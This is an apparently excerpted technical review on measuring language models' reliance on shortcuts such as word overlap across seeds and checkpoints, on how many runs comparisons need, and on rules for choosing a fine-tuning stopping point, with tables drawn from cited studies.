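The first term measures how unstable individual answers are, and the second measures how much they change together. On HANS, the first term alone would give a standard deviation of 0.10 points. Nearly all the noise comes from the second, because a model that changes its answer to one sentence pair tends to change it for other pairs from the same template. By this measure, the score is about as stable as one from 130 unrelated pairs. Generating more sentences from the same templates would hardly reduce the noise.

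Scores also fluctuate within a run. Zhou and colleagues saw swings on HANS throughout training, and very large differences between neighbouring checkpoints on a test of numerical reasoning. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) averages scores on BLiMP, a test of grammar, over the second half of training because the differences of interest are smaller than the variation between checkpoints of one run. In *Signal and Noise* (2025), averaging over checkpoints improved predictions of larger models' scores on 20 of 30 tasks. Averaging works best where scores fluctuate around a steady level. In the first few hundred steps of fine-tuning, reliance on a shortcut may be rising steeply, and averaging would blur that rise.

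### Variation from pretraining

Most studies of BERT start from the same released weights, so varying the fine-tuning seed captures only part of the randomness in training. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained BERT-base 25 times with different seeds and fine-tuned each model five times. They measured how often two fine-tuned models gave the same answer.

| Models compared | Agreement on MNLI (%) | Agreement on inconsistent HANS examples (%) |
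|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining run | 93.6 | 88.3 |
| Different pretraining runs | 90.1 | 81.9 |

Accuracy on the inconsistent examples varied by almost 20 points depending on the pretraining seed. Extra fine-tuning runs from the same weights don't measure this variation, so they support a conclusion about the released BERT but not about other models pretrained the same way.

Other kinds of diagnostic test have the same weakness. In *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021) tested five BERT-base and five BERT-large models for social bias. Models of the same size differed only in their pretraining seed. One test, CrowS-Pairs, measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a matching sentence without the stereotype, so 50% means no preference. For religious stereotypes, the base models averaged 68.9% with a standard deviation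 of 8 points. On another test, which compares the models' internal representations of sentences, models with different seeds could lead to opposite conclusions. Yet after fine-tuning, the base models had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points on one of them. Aribandi and colleagues advise researchers to apply a single diagnostic result only to the checkpoint it came from.

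### How many runs an early-late comparison needs

Suppose a researcher wants to know how accuracy on the inconsistent examples changes between an early and a late checkpoint. Let σ_E and σ_L be the standard deviations of the early and late scores across n runs, and ρ the correlation between them. The standard error of the average change is:

√((σ_E² + σ_L² − 2ρσ_Eσ_L) / n)

If the early and late scores come from separate runs, ρ is zero. If they come from the same runs, ρ is probably positive, because a run that does unusually well early may also do well late. This shared advantage cancels out in the difference between the two scores. The table gives 95% margins of error in points, assuming a standard deviation of 12 at both stages.

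| Runs | Separate early and late runs | Same runs, ρ = 0.5 | Same runs, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±27 | ±30 | ±19 |
| 5 | ±18 | ±15 | ±9 |
| 10 | ±11 | ±9 | ±5 |
| 20 | ±8 | ±6 | ±4 |

The column for separate runs assumes the listed number of runs at each stage, so that design also requires more training. Three runs are too few with either design unless the change is very large. Five paired runs are enough to establish a change like the 40 points that Bandel and colleagues found in BERT-base between one and six epochs. Establishing a change of 10 points takes at least 10 paired runs, and a change of 5 points takes 20 or more. Models whose scores vary less than BERT-base's would need fewer runs.

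Pairing may reduce the noise less than the last column suggests. After one epoch, BERT-base gets almost every inconsistent lexical-overlap example wrong, so its early scores can hardly vary and are little help in predicting the late ones. If σ_E is zero, the margins are the same as in the ρ = 0.5 column. But pairing also keeps the software, data and pretrained weights the same at both stages, and saving an extra checkpoint takes almost no extra effort.

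Sellam and colleagues developed the Multi-Bootstrap for comparisons of this kind. It draws seeds and test examples at random, with replacement, and calculates the average difference between two sets of models on that draw. Repeating this many times shows how much the difference depends on the particular seeds and examples. In a paired comparison, each draw uses the same seeds and examples for both sets.

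A paired comparison of BERT after 1 million and 2 million pretraining steps, with five seeds, found that average MNLI accuracy after fine-tuning rose from 83.7% to 84.4%. Across 1,000 draws, the two checkpoints' score ranges overlapped heavily, but the later checkpoint scored higher in nearly every draw. Pairing therefore made it possible to detect a 0.7-point gain that an unpaired comparison could easily have missed.

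### Checkpoints saved at a high learning rate

Two checkpoints from one run usually differ in learning rate as well as in the amount of training. Bandel and colleagues saved the one-epoch checkpoints of their six-epoch runs while the learning rate was still near its peak, so completed one-epoch runs would have produced different models.

*No Train No Gain* (2023) warns against treating such checkpoints as finished models, because models tend to perform best only once the learning rate has fully decayed. *ZEMA* (2026), which introduces a new training algorithm, likewise notes that its own score after 0.4 billion tokens of a 3.2-billion-token run is not the score that a run planned to end at 0.4 billion would give.

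It's hard to predict whether a model taken after the first epoch of a six-epoch run will score higher or lower on a diagnostic than one from a completed one-epoch run. The sum of the learning rates over all steps roughly indicates how far training can move the weights. By the end of the first epoch, this sum is 57% larger in the six-epoch run than in a one-epoch run with the same peak rate and the same share of warmup steps. The model from the longer run may therefore be further along in training. But its weights are also still receiving large, noisy updates, and on HANS a small change in the weights can flip the answers to a whole template.

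Learning rate probably doesn't explain all of the change in BERT-base, because models trained for longer also scored higher in a comparison of completed runs. The 100 models in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* averaged 28% on the inconsistent lexical-overlap examples after their full three epochs, while the models that Bandel and colleagues trained for the full six epochs had a median of 43.5%. However, the two groups used different settings, and the difference is not much larger than one standard deviation between runs.

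The most direct way to avoid the problem is to train a separate run for each length, let its learning rate decay fully, and use the same seeds at every length. For lengths of one to six epochs, this takes 21 epochs of training per seed instead of six.

A design that needs less compute keeps the learning rate constant in a main run and lowers it only in short branches, each producing a finished model. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining with this kind of schedule, used partly to make checkpoints at different token budgets comparable. In a trial at the 100,000-step scale, a final decay of 20,000 steps gave a lower loss than a conventional schedule that lowers the rate throughout.

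For fine-tuning, a main run of five and a half epochs with six half-epoch branches would produce a finished model at each epoch from one to six, using 8.5 epochs of training in total. But the constant learning rate could lower the late scores, as it did in the long runs by Ren and colleagues.

Unfinished checkpoints are less of a problem if the question is only which of two methods is ahead at a given step. As *ZEMA* notes, the comparison remains fair if both methods follow the same schedule. It doesn't show how either method would perform in a run planned to end at that step.

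### Methods compared at a single stage

McCoy and colleagues reported in 2019 that BERT-base scored 53.8% on HANS, and Tu and colleagues got 62.5% just by fine-tuning it for longer. If a new debiasing method, designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts, also brings BERT-base to 62.5%, the method may add nothing, even though the score is 8.7 points above the 2019 figure.

This mistake is especially easy to make with methods that add a phase of training. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues avoided it with their random-example control. *No Train No Gain* describes the same mistake in research on faster training. If a new method finishes sooner, researchers may compare it with a baseline that is still partway through its learning-rate schedule, even though the baseline might have done just as well in the same time with a shorter schedule.

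A higher score can also come from the rule for choosing a checkpoint. Zhou and colleagues held back a fifth of HANS for testing. On that fifth, BERT-base averaged 61.6% when they chose checkpoints by MNLI accuracy and 64.3% when they chose them by accuracy on the rest of HANS. A method that uses HANS to choose its checkpoint would therefore have an advantage of almost three points over a baseline that doesn't.

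Rankings of training methods have the same weakness, as Jin and colleagues argued about the claim that reinforcement learning generalises better than supervised fine-tuning. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compares supervised fine-tuning with DPO, which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and KTO, which trains on single answers marked as good or bad. The researchers used Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion weights and planted a spurious cue in the data at a strength of 10% or 90%.

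On one instruction-following task with the cue at 90%, average accuracy was 39.9% for KTO, 37.1% for DPO and 32.9% for supervised fine-tuning. But supervised fine-tuning ran for three epochs and the other two methods for one. If reliance on the planted cue grows during training, the extra epochs could explain why supervised fine-tuning scored lowest. Testing all three methods after each epoch would help separate the effect of the method from the effect of training length, though an epoch of DPO isn't the same amount of training as an epoch of supervised fine-tuning.

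On a second instruction-following task, with the cue at 10%, DPO averaged 11.9%, while KTO got 0.2% and supervised fine-tuning got 0%. Almost all of DPO's lead came from one run, in which the 3-billion-weight model scored 34.0%. The two larger models scored 1.3% and 0.3%. With only one checkpoint for each condition, we can't tell whether DPO suits the small model or that run was lucky.

Even within one method, an early ranking may not last. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) measures how well the ranking of DPO settings during training matches the final ranking. For several sets of runs, the match kept fluctuating even after the early ranking had become informative. The researchers therefore use early scores to decide which runs to train further, and don't recommend one stopping point for all runs.

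### What recent scores show about larger models

*Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* reports the most detailed recent HANS results for larger models. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 MNLI examples in three ways. Plain fine-tuning used the examples unchanged. The second method put an instruction before each example, telling the model not to answer "entailment" merely because the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. The third, the researchers' own Contrastive Prior Steering (CPS), trains on each example alone, with the helpful instruction, and with a misleading one, and makes the right answer less likely after the misleading instruction.

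| Model | Training | MNLI (%) | HANS, consistent (%) | HANS, inconsistent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Plain | 92.0 | 99.9 | 39.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With instruction | 91.7 | 98.9 | 42.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CPS | 91.5 | 98.7 | 47.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Plain | 92.8 | 99.2 | 45.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | With instruction | 92.8 | 99.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | CPS | 92.9 | 99.0 | 50.3 |

The MNLI scores look high partly because the researchers merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label, so they aren't comparable with the three-label scores of BERT and RoBERTa. On the inconsistent examples, the instruction raised Llama's accuracy by 3.1 points and lowered Qwen's by 1.7. The paper doesn't report how much these results vary between seeds, so both changes could be noise.

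All six models are probably early on the training curve. A random sample of 1,000 MNLI examples would include only about two full-overlap counterexamples. The 39.2% score for plain fine-tuning therefore shows that Llama relies heavily on overlap after training on a small sample, but not whether it would still do so after several epochs on the full dataset.

The HANS results also don't show how much of CPS's advantage comes from training on three versions of every example. For some other tasks, the researchers included a control that trains on the same three versions but always makes the right answer more likely. In one task, the model had to choose a diagnosis for a patient despite a misleading suggestion in the case description. Accuracy was 37.0% with plain fine-tuning, 40.9% with the control and 45.2% with CPS, so the control achieved almost half of the gain.

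A small arithmetic task in the same paper shows how much the stage of training can matter. Each training example gives two numbers and an answer, such as 13, 17 and 15. The answer is always 2 more than the first number and 2 less than the second, so the data don't show which rule is intended. After one epoch, CPS models followed the intended rule on 94.5% of test examples, compared with 1.5% for plain fine-tuning, a gap of 93 points. In the final results, the figures were 96.3% and 65.3%, a gap of 31 points. The paper has no such early measurements for HANS.

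Zhang and Pavlick's Llama-2-7B models cover a wider range of training-set sizes, but they are separate models, not successive checkpoints of one run. Further training on real MNLI pairs usually raised HANS accuracy more, or lowered it less, than further training on machine-written pairs. The overlap rule held to a similar degree in both kinds of data, with counterexamples making up 10.1% of the full-overlap pairs in the real data and 8.3% in the machine-written data.

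None of these HANS results cover a large model from its zero-shot score through several epochs on the full dataset, so they can't show whether such a model would start relying on the heuristic early and stop later, as smaller models seem to.

### What to report

To place a diagnostic score on a training curve, a reader needs to know:

- the diagnostic scores at several checkpoints, including a zero-shot score if the model uses a prompt, and several from the first epoch
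- accuracy on the consistent and inconsistent examples separately, along with ordinary accuracy
- the number of seeds, the score of each run, and whether all runs started from the same pretrained weights
- the number of update steps and the batch size, as well as the number of epochs
- the number of distinct training examples and, where possible, how many of them are counterexamples
- the learning-rate schedule, and whether each checkpoint comes from the middle or the end of it
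- the rule for selecting the checkpoint, and whether it used any of the diagnostic data

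## Choosing a stopping point

Fine-tuning produces many checkpoints, but usually only one is used. The common rules for choosing it rely on validation data from the same distribution as the training data, where the shortcut is right about as often as in training. Other rules use a diagnostic set, group labels or a measure of which words influence the model's answers.

| Rule | What it needs | When it fails |
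|---|---|---|
| Keep the last checkpoint | A training length fixed in advance | Out-of-distribution accuracy falls during the run |
| Lowest validation loss | Validation examples with reference answers | The loss rises while the answers still improve |
| Highest validation accuracy | Validation examples and time to generate answers | Counterexamples are too rare to affect the score |
| Best diagnostic or worst-group score | A known shortcut, with test examples or group labels for it | The set is small, or the model relies on another shortcut |
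| Stable attributions | Gradients from every checkpoint | The model relies on the shortcut steadily |

### Rules based on ordinary validation data

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested the common rules on 60 completed runs in mathematics, each with 10 to 31 saved checkpoints. The runs covered 19 configurations of model, dataset and training method, with models of 1.7 to 14 billion weights. Most used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

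The researchers used each rule to choose a checkpoint based on a little over 300 validation examples, then scored that checkpoint on separate test questions. They repeated the comparison on 12 new runs with commonsense questions, using 1,024 questions for validation and 4,000 for testing. Besides loss and accuracy, they tried a rule that needs no labels. It finds the most common answer to each question among a run's checkpoints, then selects the checkpoint that matches those answers most often.

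The table shows how far the chosen checkpoint was above or below the last one, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Rule | Mathematics | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation loss | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |
| Most accurate generated answers | +0.01 (−0.33 to +0.35) | +0.09 (−0.06 to +0.22) |
| Most agreement with other checkpoints | +0.15 (−0.08 to +0.37) | +0.12 (−0.03 to +0.28) |

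Choosing by validation loss was worse than keeping the last checkpoint. The other two rules beat validation loss, but neither clearly beat the last checkpoint. Their intervals include zero, so a small gain or a small loss is possible. In a further test on 12 mathematics runs, with 1,024 validation questions, choosing by validation loss was only 0.10 points worse than keeping the last checkpoint, with an interval from −0.97 to +1.36, so it may not be worse in every setting.

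Using the full validation set instead of 32 examples improved the accuracy rule's choices by 0.32 points in mathematics and 0.87 in commonsense. In mathematics, though, its choices with 32 examples had scored about 0.3 points below the last checkpoint, so the extra data mostly brought them level with that checkpoint.

In a larger set of 75 runs, the best and worst checkpoints of a run were typically 3.5 points apart, but it was hard to tell which one was best. When Chang and colleagues picked the checkpoint that was most accurate on half of the test questions, it beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half but by only 0.05 points on the other half, so nearly all of the apparent gain was luck with particular questions.

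The learning rate fell linearly during training, which probably favours the last checkpoint. Most of the runs were also short, at about three epochs. The result is a good reason to keep the last checkpoint of a planned run, but a weaker reason to keep the last checkpoint of a run with no planned end.

A more important limit is that all these tests are in-distribution. The mathematics training data are rewritten questions from the same two sources as the test questions. If a model lost out-of-distribution accuracy, as the card-game models did, this comparison would not show it.

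Validation accuracy has the same limitation, and for MNLI we can estimate its size. The training set has 727 clear counterexamples to the overlap rule among 392,702 pairs, so 10,000 validation pairs drawn in the same way would contain about 19. Getting all 19 right instead of all 19 wrong would raise accuracy by only 0.19 points. The sampling error on 10,000 pairs is about 0.37 points at 84% accuracy, so even a complete change in how the model treats these counterexamples would be hard to distinguish from sampling error.

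### When the loss rises and the answers improve

Validation loss and accuracy can rise together, because the loss depends heavily on how confident the model is when it is wrong. Suppose an early checkpoint gives the right label 70% probability on 90 of 100 examples and 30% on the other 10. Its accuracy is 90% and its average loss is 0.44. A later checkpoint gives the right label 99.9% on 92 examples and 0.1% on the other 8. Its accuracy is 92%, but its loss is 0.55. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would mean using the early one, which makes more mistakes.

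Loss can also be a poor guide when the model writes out a solution, because it measures how probable the model finds one reference solution, and a different solution can be just as good. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 300 science questions from GPQA. Between epochs 2 and 10, perplexity on the remaining questions rose from 4.5 to 40.5, while accuracy went from 21.6% to 25.0%. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so choosing by either one gives the same checkpoint.

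*Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* found the same divergence in agents trained on some kinds of household task in ALFWorld, a simulated environment, and tested on others. For example, a model might learn to clean an object and then have to heat one. Validation loss reached its minimum within the first few epochs, but success on both familiar and harder tasks often kept rising, and some of the best checkpoints came near the end of the 50-epoch runs. The same happened in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science tasks.

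These curves are noisy. ALFWorld has only 61 hard test tasks, so a success rate of 30% has a standard error of about 6 points, and some late checkpoints did much worse than their neighbours. The constant learning rate may have contributed to these drops, as it seems to have done in the long runs by Ren and colleagues. The overall rise in both environments is better evidence than the position of any one peak. Because loss was a poor guide, the researchers fixed the training length for their main comparisons at 10 epochs for ALFWorld and 30 for ScienceWorld.

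A model can also keep improving on hard tasks and still fail most of them. In the main comparison, an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model succeeded on 98.6% of the easy ALFWorld tasks and 34.4% of the hard ones.

Stopping at the lowest loss usually means stopping early, so it might still protect out-of-distribution accuracy. Ruan and colleagues compared the two validation rules on two models fine-tuned on mathematics for ten epochs, one with LoRA and the other with PiSSA, a variant with different starting values for the added matrices. The last row for each method shows the checkpoint with the highest out-of-distribution accuracy, which can be chosen only by looking at the test scores.

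| Method | Rule | Epoch chosen | In-distribution (%) | Out-of-distribution (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Lowest validation loss | 2 | 51.70 | 70.56 |
| LoRA | Highest validation accuracy | 9 | 53.00 | 67.88 |
| LoRA | Best out-of-distribution score | 1 | 51.25 | 71.32 |
| PiSSA | Lowest validation loss | 2 | 48.45 | 65.46 |
| PiSSA | Highest validation accuracy | 10 | 51.40 | 65.52 |
| PiSSA | Best out-of-distribution score | 1 | 48.55 | 68.04 |

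With LoRA, the lowest-loss checkpoint was 1.3 points worse in distribution but 2.7 points better out of distribution. With PiSSA, it was almost 3 points worse in distribution and no better out of distribution. Ruan and colleagues recommend training for one to four epochs, or taking the most accurate checkpoint among those whose perplexity is still within a chosen range. That seems sensible for runs like theirs, but it would have been poor advice for BERT on MNLI, where Tu and colleagues saw HANS accuracy rise until about the tenth epoch.

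### Stable attributions

Another approach is to stop when each token's influence on the model's answer stops changing. In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Dhayalkar (2026) fine-tuned two small encoders, DistilBERT and MiniLM, for five epochs and measured this influence, called attribution, after each epoch. A token's attribution is its input vector multiplied by the gradient for the correct label. Dhayalkar took absolute values and scaled them to add up to 1 within each example.

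Attribution drift is the change in these values from one epoch to the next:

D_t = 1 − average of ρ(attributions at epoch t, attributions at epoch t − 1)

Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the tokens from most to least influential, and the average covers 500 validation examples. If the order stays the same, the drift is zero. The threshold τ is the median of all the drift values in the run, and the recommended stopping point is the earliest epoch t for which:

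(D_t + D_{t+1}) / 2 ≤ τ

All eight combinations of model, dataset and training condition gave epoch 3, with three seeds each. This consistency follows from the arithmetic of a five-epoch run whenever drift falls steadily. Such a run has four drift values, D₂ > D₃ > D₄ > D₅, and their median is (D₃ + D₄)/2. At epoch 2 the rule's left side is (D₂ + D₃)/2, which is above the median. At epoch 3 it is (D₃ + D₄)/2, which equals the median, so the rule stops there however much or little the drift has fallen.

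Dhayalkar also planted a shortcut by putting an artificial token tied to the label before the text in 80% of the training examples. The validation examples had no such tokens. The planted token's share of total attribution peaked near epoch 3, the recommended stopping point. Validation accuracy stayed fairly high. On movie reviews, for example, DistilBERT scored 88.0% at epoch 3 and 89.9% at its best epoch.

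So the rule would have kept a checkpoint from about when the planted token had the most influence. This is unsurprising, because a model that always uses the same bad cue has very stable attributions, and the rule checks only for stability. The paper suggests that stopping near this point can preserve robustness, but reports no test on HANS or any other diagnostic set.

The attribution measurements are more useful than the stopping rule. Someone who already suspects that a particular word is a shortcut can track its share of attribution through training, as Dhayalkar did. This is harder for word overlap because the cue is a relation between two sentences rather than a single token.

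### Selecting on a diagnostic set

If the shortcut is known, researchers can choose the checkpoint that scores best on a diagnostic set. Zhou and colleagues gained almost three points on a held-back part of HANS by choosing checkpoints with the rest of it. But the score used to select a checkpoint is no longer a fair estimate of how good that checkpoint is, as the drop from 1.33 to 0.05 points in the comparison by Chang and colleagues shows. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the checkpoint on one part of the diagnostic set and reporting its score on the other.

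Small sets make this difficult. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent items is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For the 677 evaluation pairs of PAWS-QQP and an accuracy of 40%, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 677), or about 1.9 points, and the 95% margin is about ±3.7 points. Splitting the set in half raises the standard error to 2.7 points and the margin to ±5.2.

The heuristic gap is noisier still, because it is the difference between two accuracies, each measured on only some of the pairs. About 28% of the evaluation pairs are paraphrases, so half the set has about 95 paraphrases and 243 non-paraphrases. If a model gets 90% of the paraphrases and 25% of the non-paraphrases right, the standard errors of the two accuracies are about 3.1 and 2.8 points, and the standard error of the gap is about 4.2 points. Bandel and colleagues found a total change of 5.1 points in RoBERTa-large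 on QQP between one and six epochs.

Comparing two checkpoints on the same pairs is more precise, because only the pairs that one checkpoint gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If these make up only 10% of the set, the standard error of a small difference is about √(0.1/677), or 1.2 points, on the full set and 1.7 points on half of it. Either is small enough to detect a five-point change but not a two-point change.

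Choosing a checkpoint is easier with PAWS-QQP because almost 12,000 of its 12,665 pairs lie outside the evaluation set. If those pairs aren't used in training, they can be used to compare checkpoints, with a standard error below half a point on each checkpoint's score. All 677 evaluation pairs then remain for the final score.

HANS has many examples but few templates, and a model's answers within a template tend to change together. A random split would put examples from every template in both halves, so a checkpoint that scored well by chance on the half used for selection would also score well on the half used for reporting. It is better to split by template, for instance by choosing the checkpoint on swapped subjects and relative clauses and reporting results on prepositional phrases and conjunctions.

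Even a careful split tests only one shortcut. A checkpoint that resists word overlap may still treat "never" as a sign of contradiction, so it is worth testing a second shortcut without using the result to choose the checkpoint. In image classification, there is evidence that reducing a model's reliance on one cue can increase its reliance on another. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (Arefin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in UrbanCars, a dataset in which both the background and a nearby object predict the type of car.

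General out-of-distribution benchmarks can also disagree about when to stop. Ren and colleagues tracked Qwen2.5-7B through 640 steps of training on mathematics.

| Step | GPQA-Diamond (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 30.5 |
| 20 | 11.4 | 8.8 | 34.8 |
| 160 | 7.2 | 16.0 | 29.0 |
| 480 | 8.2 | 21.2 | 32.1 |
| 640 | 7.4 | 20.5 | 31.7 |

The model does better at step 20 on the science and instruction-following tests, but better at step 480 on MMLU-Pro. Guessing among GPQA's four options would give 25%, so scores this low probably depend more on whether the model finishes its answer than on its knowledge of science. A researcher who ran only one of these tests would still have had a clear choice of stopping point, but it might have been wrong.

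The same care is necessary when comparing two training methods by their best checkpoints. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) compared training Qwen2.5-7B on data the model assigned low likelihood with training it on data it assigned high likelihood. The low-likelihood data led to the higher peak on 6 of 10 benchmarks, but to the higher average score at only 5 of 20 matched checkpoints. Scores from the low-likelihood data fluctuated more, and a more variable curve is more likely to have a high peak.

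### Early stopping with and without group labels

For worst-group accuracy, the choice of checkpoint can matter more than the training method. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that balancing classes or groups matched more elaborate methods. They concluded that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

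Arefin and colleagues compared three stopping criteria for one training method. The method divides each image into regions, groups similar regions into "concepts" without human labels, and shows the classifier rare concepts more often. Each criterion used validation accuracy, measured on the worst group defined by human labels, the worst group defined by the discovered concepts, or all examples. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

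| Validation score used for stopping | Waterbirds (%) | CelebA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst group, human labels | 90.6 | 88.0 |
| Worst group, inferred labels | 89.0 | 89.2 |
| Average accuracy | 90.6 | 81.1 |

The stopping criterion made almost no difference on Waterbirds. On CelebA, stopping by average accuracy gave scores 7 or 8 points lower, a difference well above the standard deviations of 1 to 3 points. Blond men make up less than 1% of the CelebA training pictures, so if the validation pictures are similar, accuracy on blond men barely affects the average.

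Other methods depend on the labels much more. On CelebA, Just Train Twice reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.5% with group labels in the validation set and 40.6% without them, which is below the 47.7% of ordinary training. These figures come from different papers, and the labels may also have helped set other options, such as how long to train the first model. The 41-point difference therefore isn't purely an effect of early stopping. It does suggest that a method described as needing no group labels for training may still depend heavily on them for choosing a stopping point and other settings.

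Inferred labels worked well for Arefin and colleagues, but Han and Zou (2024) note in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* that methods using inferred groups have often done significantly worse than methods using the true ones.

The comparison by Arefin and colleagues covers only images, where a person usually has to label the cue. A short program can label many textual cues, such as word overlap or negation, so group labels for MNLI take almost no work to produce. But validation examples from the rare groups are scarce. If the rarest group makes up 1% of the data, 1,000 validation examples contain about ten from that group, and a single answer changes the group's accuracy by about ten percentage points.

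### How much in-distribution accuracy to give up

When one checkpoint is better in distribution and another is better out of distribution, the choice depends on how much each matters. Let w be the weight on out-of-distribution accuracy and 1 − w the weight on in-distribution accuracy. If the later checkpoint gains G points in distribution and loses H points out of distribution, the earlier one has the higher weighted score when wH > (1 − w)G, or:

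w > G / (G + H)

For Qwen-2.5-7B fine-tuned on Open-R1, Jin and colleagues report averages of 59.68 in distribution and 55.26 out of distribution at the early checkpoint, and 62.47 and 51.11 at the end. So G is 2.79, H is 4.15 and the break-even weight is 2.79/6.94, or about 40%. If at least half of the model's future work resembles the out-of-distribution tests, the early checkpoint is better. The next table gives the same calculation for the 3B model and for the two methods Ruan and colleagues tested, comparing the first epoch with the one that had the highest validation accuracy.

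| Comparison | Gain in distribution, G | Loss out of distribution, H | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.79 | 4.15 | 40% |
| Jin and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-3B | 2.59 | 4.38 | 37% |
| Ruan and colleagues, LoRA | 1.75 | 3.44 | 34% |
| Ruan and colleagues, PiSSA | 2.85 | 2.52 | 53% |

These percentages are rough. In all four rows, the researchers chose the early checkpoint by its out-of-distribution score, which exaggerates H. The two Qwen models' "early" scores also match their scores before any fine-tuning, so the choice for those models is whether to fine-tune on this data at all.

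The two Qwen averages are also scored differently, because only the in-distribution tests allow several attempts per problem. With a single attempt, the in-distribution gain could be larger or smaller than 2.79 points. If it were twice as large, the break-even weight for the 7B model would rise from 40% to 57%.

The mix of tests matters at least as much. The 7B model lost 9.2 points on instruction following but only 1.1 to 1.4 on each of the three tests of knowledge and scientific reasoning. The break-even weight is 23% for someone who cares only about instruction following and 69% for someone who cares only about the other three tests. Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning can also change the tradeoff by recovering part of the loss.

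Often there is no tradeoff between in-distribution accuracy and robustness to shortcuts. RoBERTa-base improved on both MNLI and HANS between one and six epochs, so the later checkpoint is better however the two scores are weighted.

### Alternatives to stopping early

Stopping early leaves the data unchanged, so further training on it would still eventually do harm. An alternative is to add counterexamples to the data. When Min and colleagues added 1,215 swapped sentences to MNLI, accuracy on the inconsistent lexical-overlap examples rose by 45 points and MNLI accuracy did not fall. The added pairs made up only 0.3% of the training set, but they were a large addition to the examples that contain the cue. If all of them had full overlap, they raised the share of counterexamples among full-overlap pairs from 11% to 41%, using McCoy and colleagues' strict count.

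Adding counterexamples requires knowing the shortcut and being able to write or generate examples that break it. The new examples also have to vary, or the model may learn something specific to them, as BERT did with passive sentences. When these conditions are met, adding counterexamples is the best supported of these alternatives for dealing with shortcuts in language models.

Another option is to average the weights of two models. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) introduced a method called WiSE-FT for image classifiers that already work before fine-tuning. It mixes every weight of the pretrained model, θ₀, with the corresponding weight of the fine-tuned model, θ₁:

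θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

The mixture is the zero-shot model at α = 0 and the fine-tuned model at α = 1. Trying another value of α requires only another evaluation, not more training. On ImageNet and five shifted versions of it, an equal mixture (α = 0.5) came within 0.4 points of the best one on average, so tuning α made little difference. *Text Descriptions are Compressive and Invariant Representations for Visual Learning* (2023) adopted the method and describes it as helping both in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

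For text classifiers, averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights makes most sense when the model classifies through a prompt. A new classifier head has no pretrained counterpart, so averaging would mix its trained weights with random ones. Averaging keeps the model closer to its pretrained state, as the penalty used by Utama and colleagues does, but it is applied after training. I found no test of this kind of averaging on a language model with a known shortcut. Running one on RoBERTa-large with HANS would take little compute.

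The closest recent test on a language model averages two fine-tuned checkpoints. Ruan and colleagues took Llama-3.1-8B after epochs 3 and 10 and added the mean of the two weight changes to the pretrained weights:

θ = θ₀ + ½[(θ₃ − θ₀) + (θ₁₀ − θ₀)] = ½(θ₃ + θ₁₀)

The pretrained weights cancel out, so the result is the average of the two checkpoints' weights. It scored 78.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 75.6% at epoch 3 and 76.4% at epoch 10. Its out-of-distribution average was 1.2 points higher than at epoch 3 and 3.3 points higher than at epoch 10. But if both checkpoints relied on the same shortcut, there is little reason to expect their average to be free of it.

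They also changed the loss so that each token counts in proportion to one minus the probability the model gives it, which leaves memorised tokens with very little influence. Under ordinary training, out-of-distribution accuracy fell by 2.1 points between epochs 3 and 10. With the changed loss it rose by 0.7 points, so there was less reason to stop early.

### A procedure that starts with the counterexamples

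The right stopping rule depends mostly on what the training data contain, so it makes sense to count the counterexamples before training. A short program can do this for a cue such as word overlap. Some of the counterexamples should be held out for validation. A fifth of the 727 in MNLI is about 145 pairs, enough to measure an accuracy of 70% with a standard error of 3.8 points. The run should save several checkpoints in the first epoch and one after each later epoch. If the run uses a prompt, it should also save the zero-shot model.

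If the training data contains counterexamples to the shortcut, training should continue well past the point where ordinary accuracy levels off, and the learning rate should decay fully. For models like BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI, the evidence points to roughly six to ten epochs. The last checkpoint should be kept unless accuracy on held-back counterexamples has clearly fallen. The mean of accuracy on shortcut-consistent and shortcut-inconsistent examples should also have risen. If accuracy on the counterexamples is still low and flat, adding more varied counterexamples will probably help more than training for more epochs.

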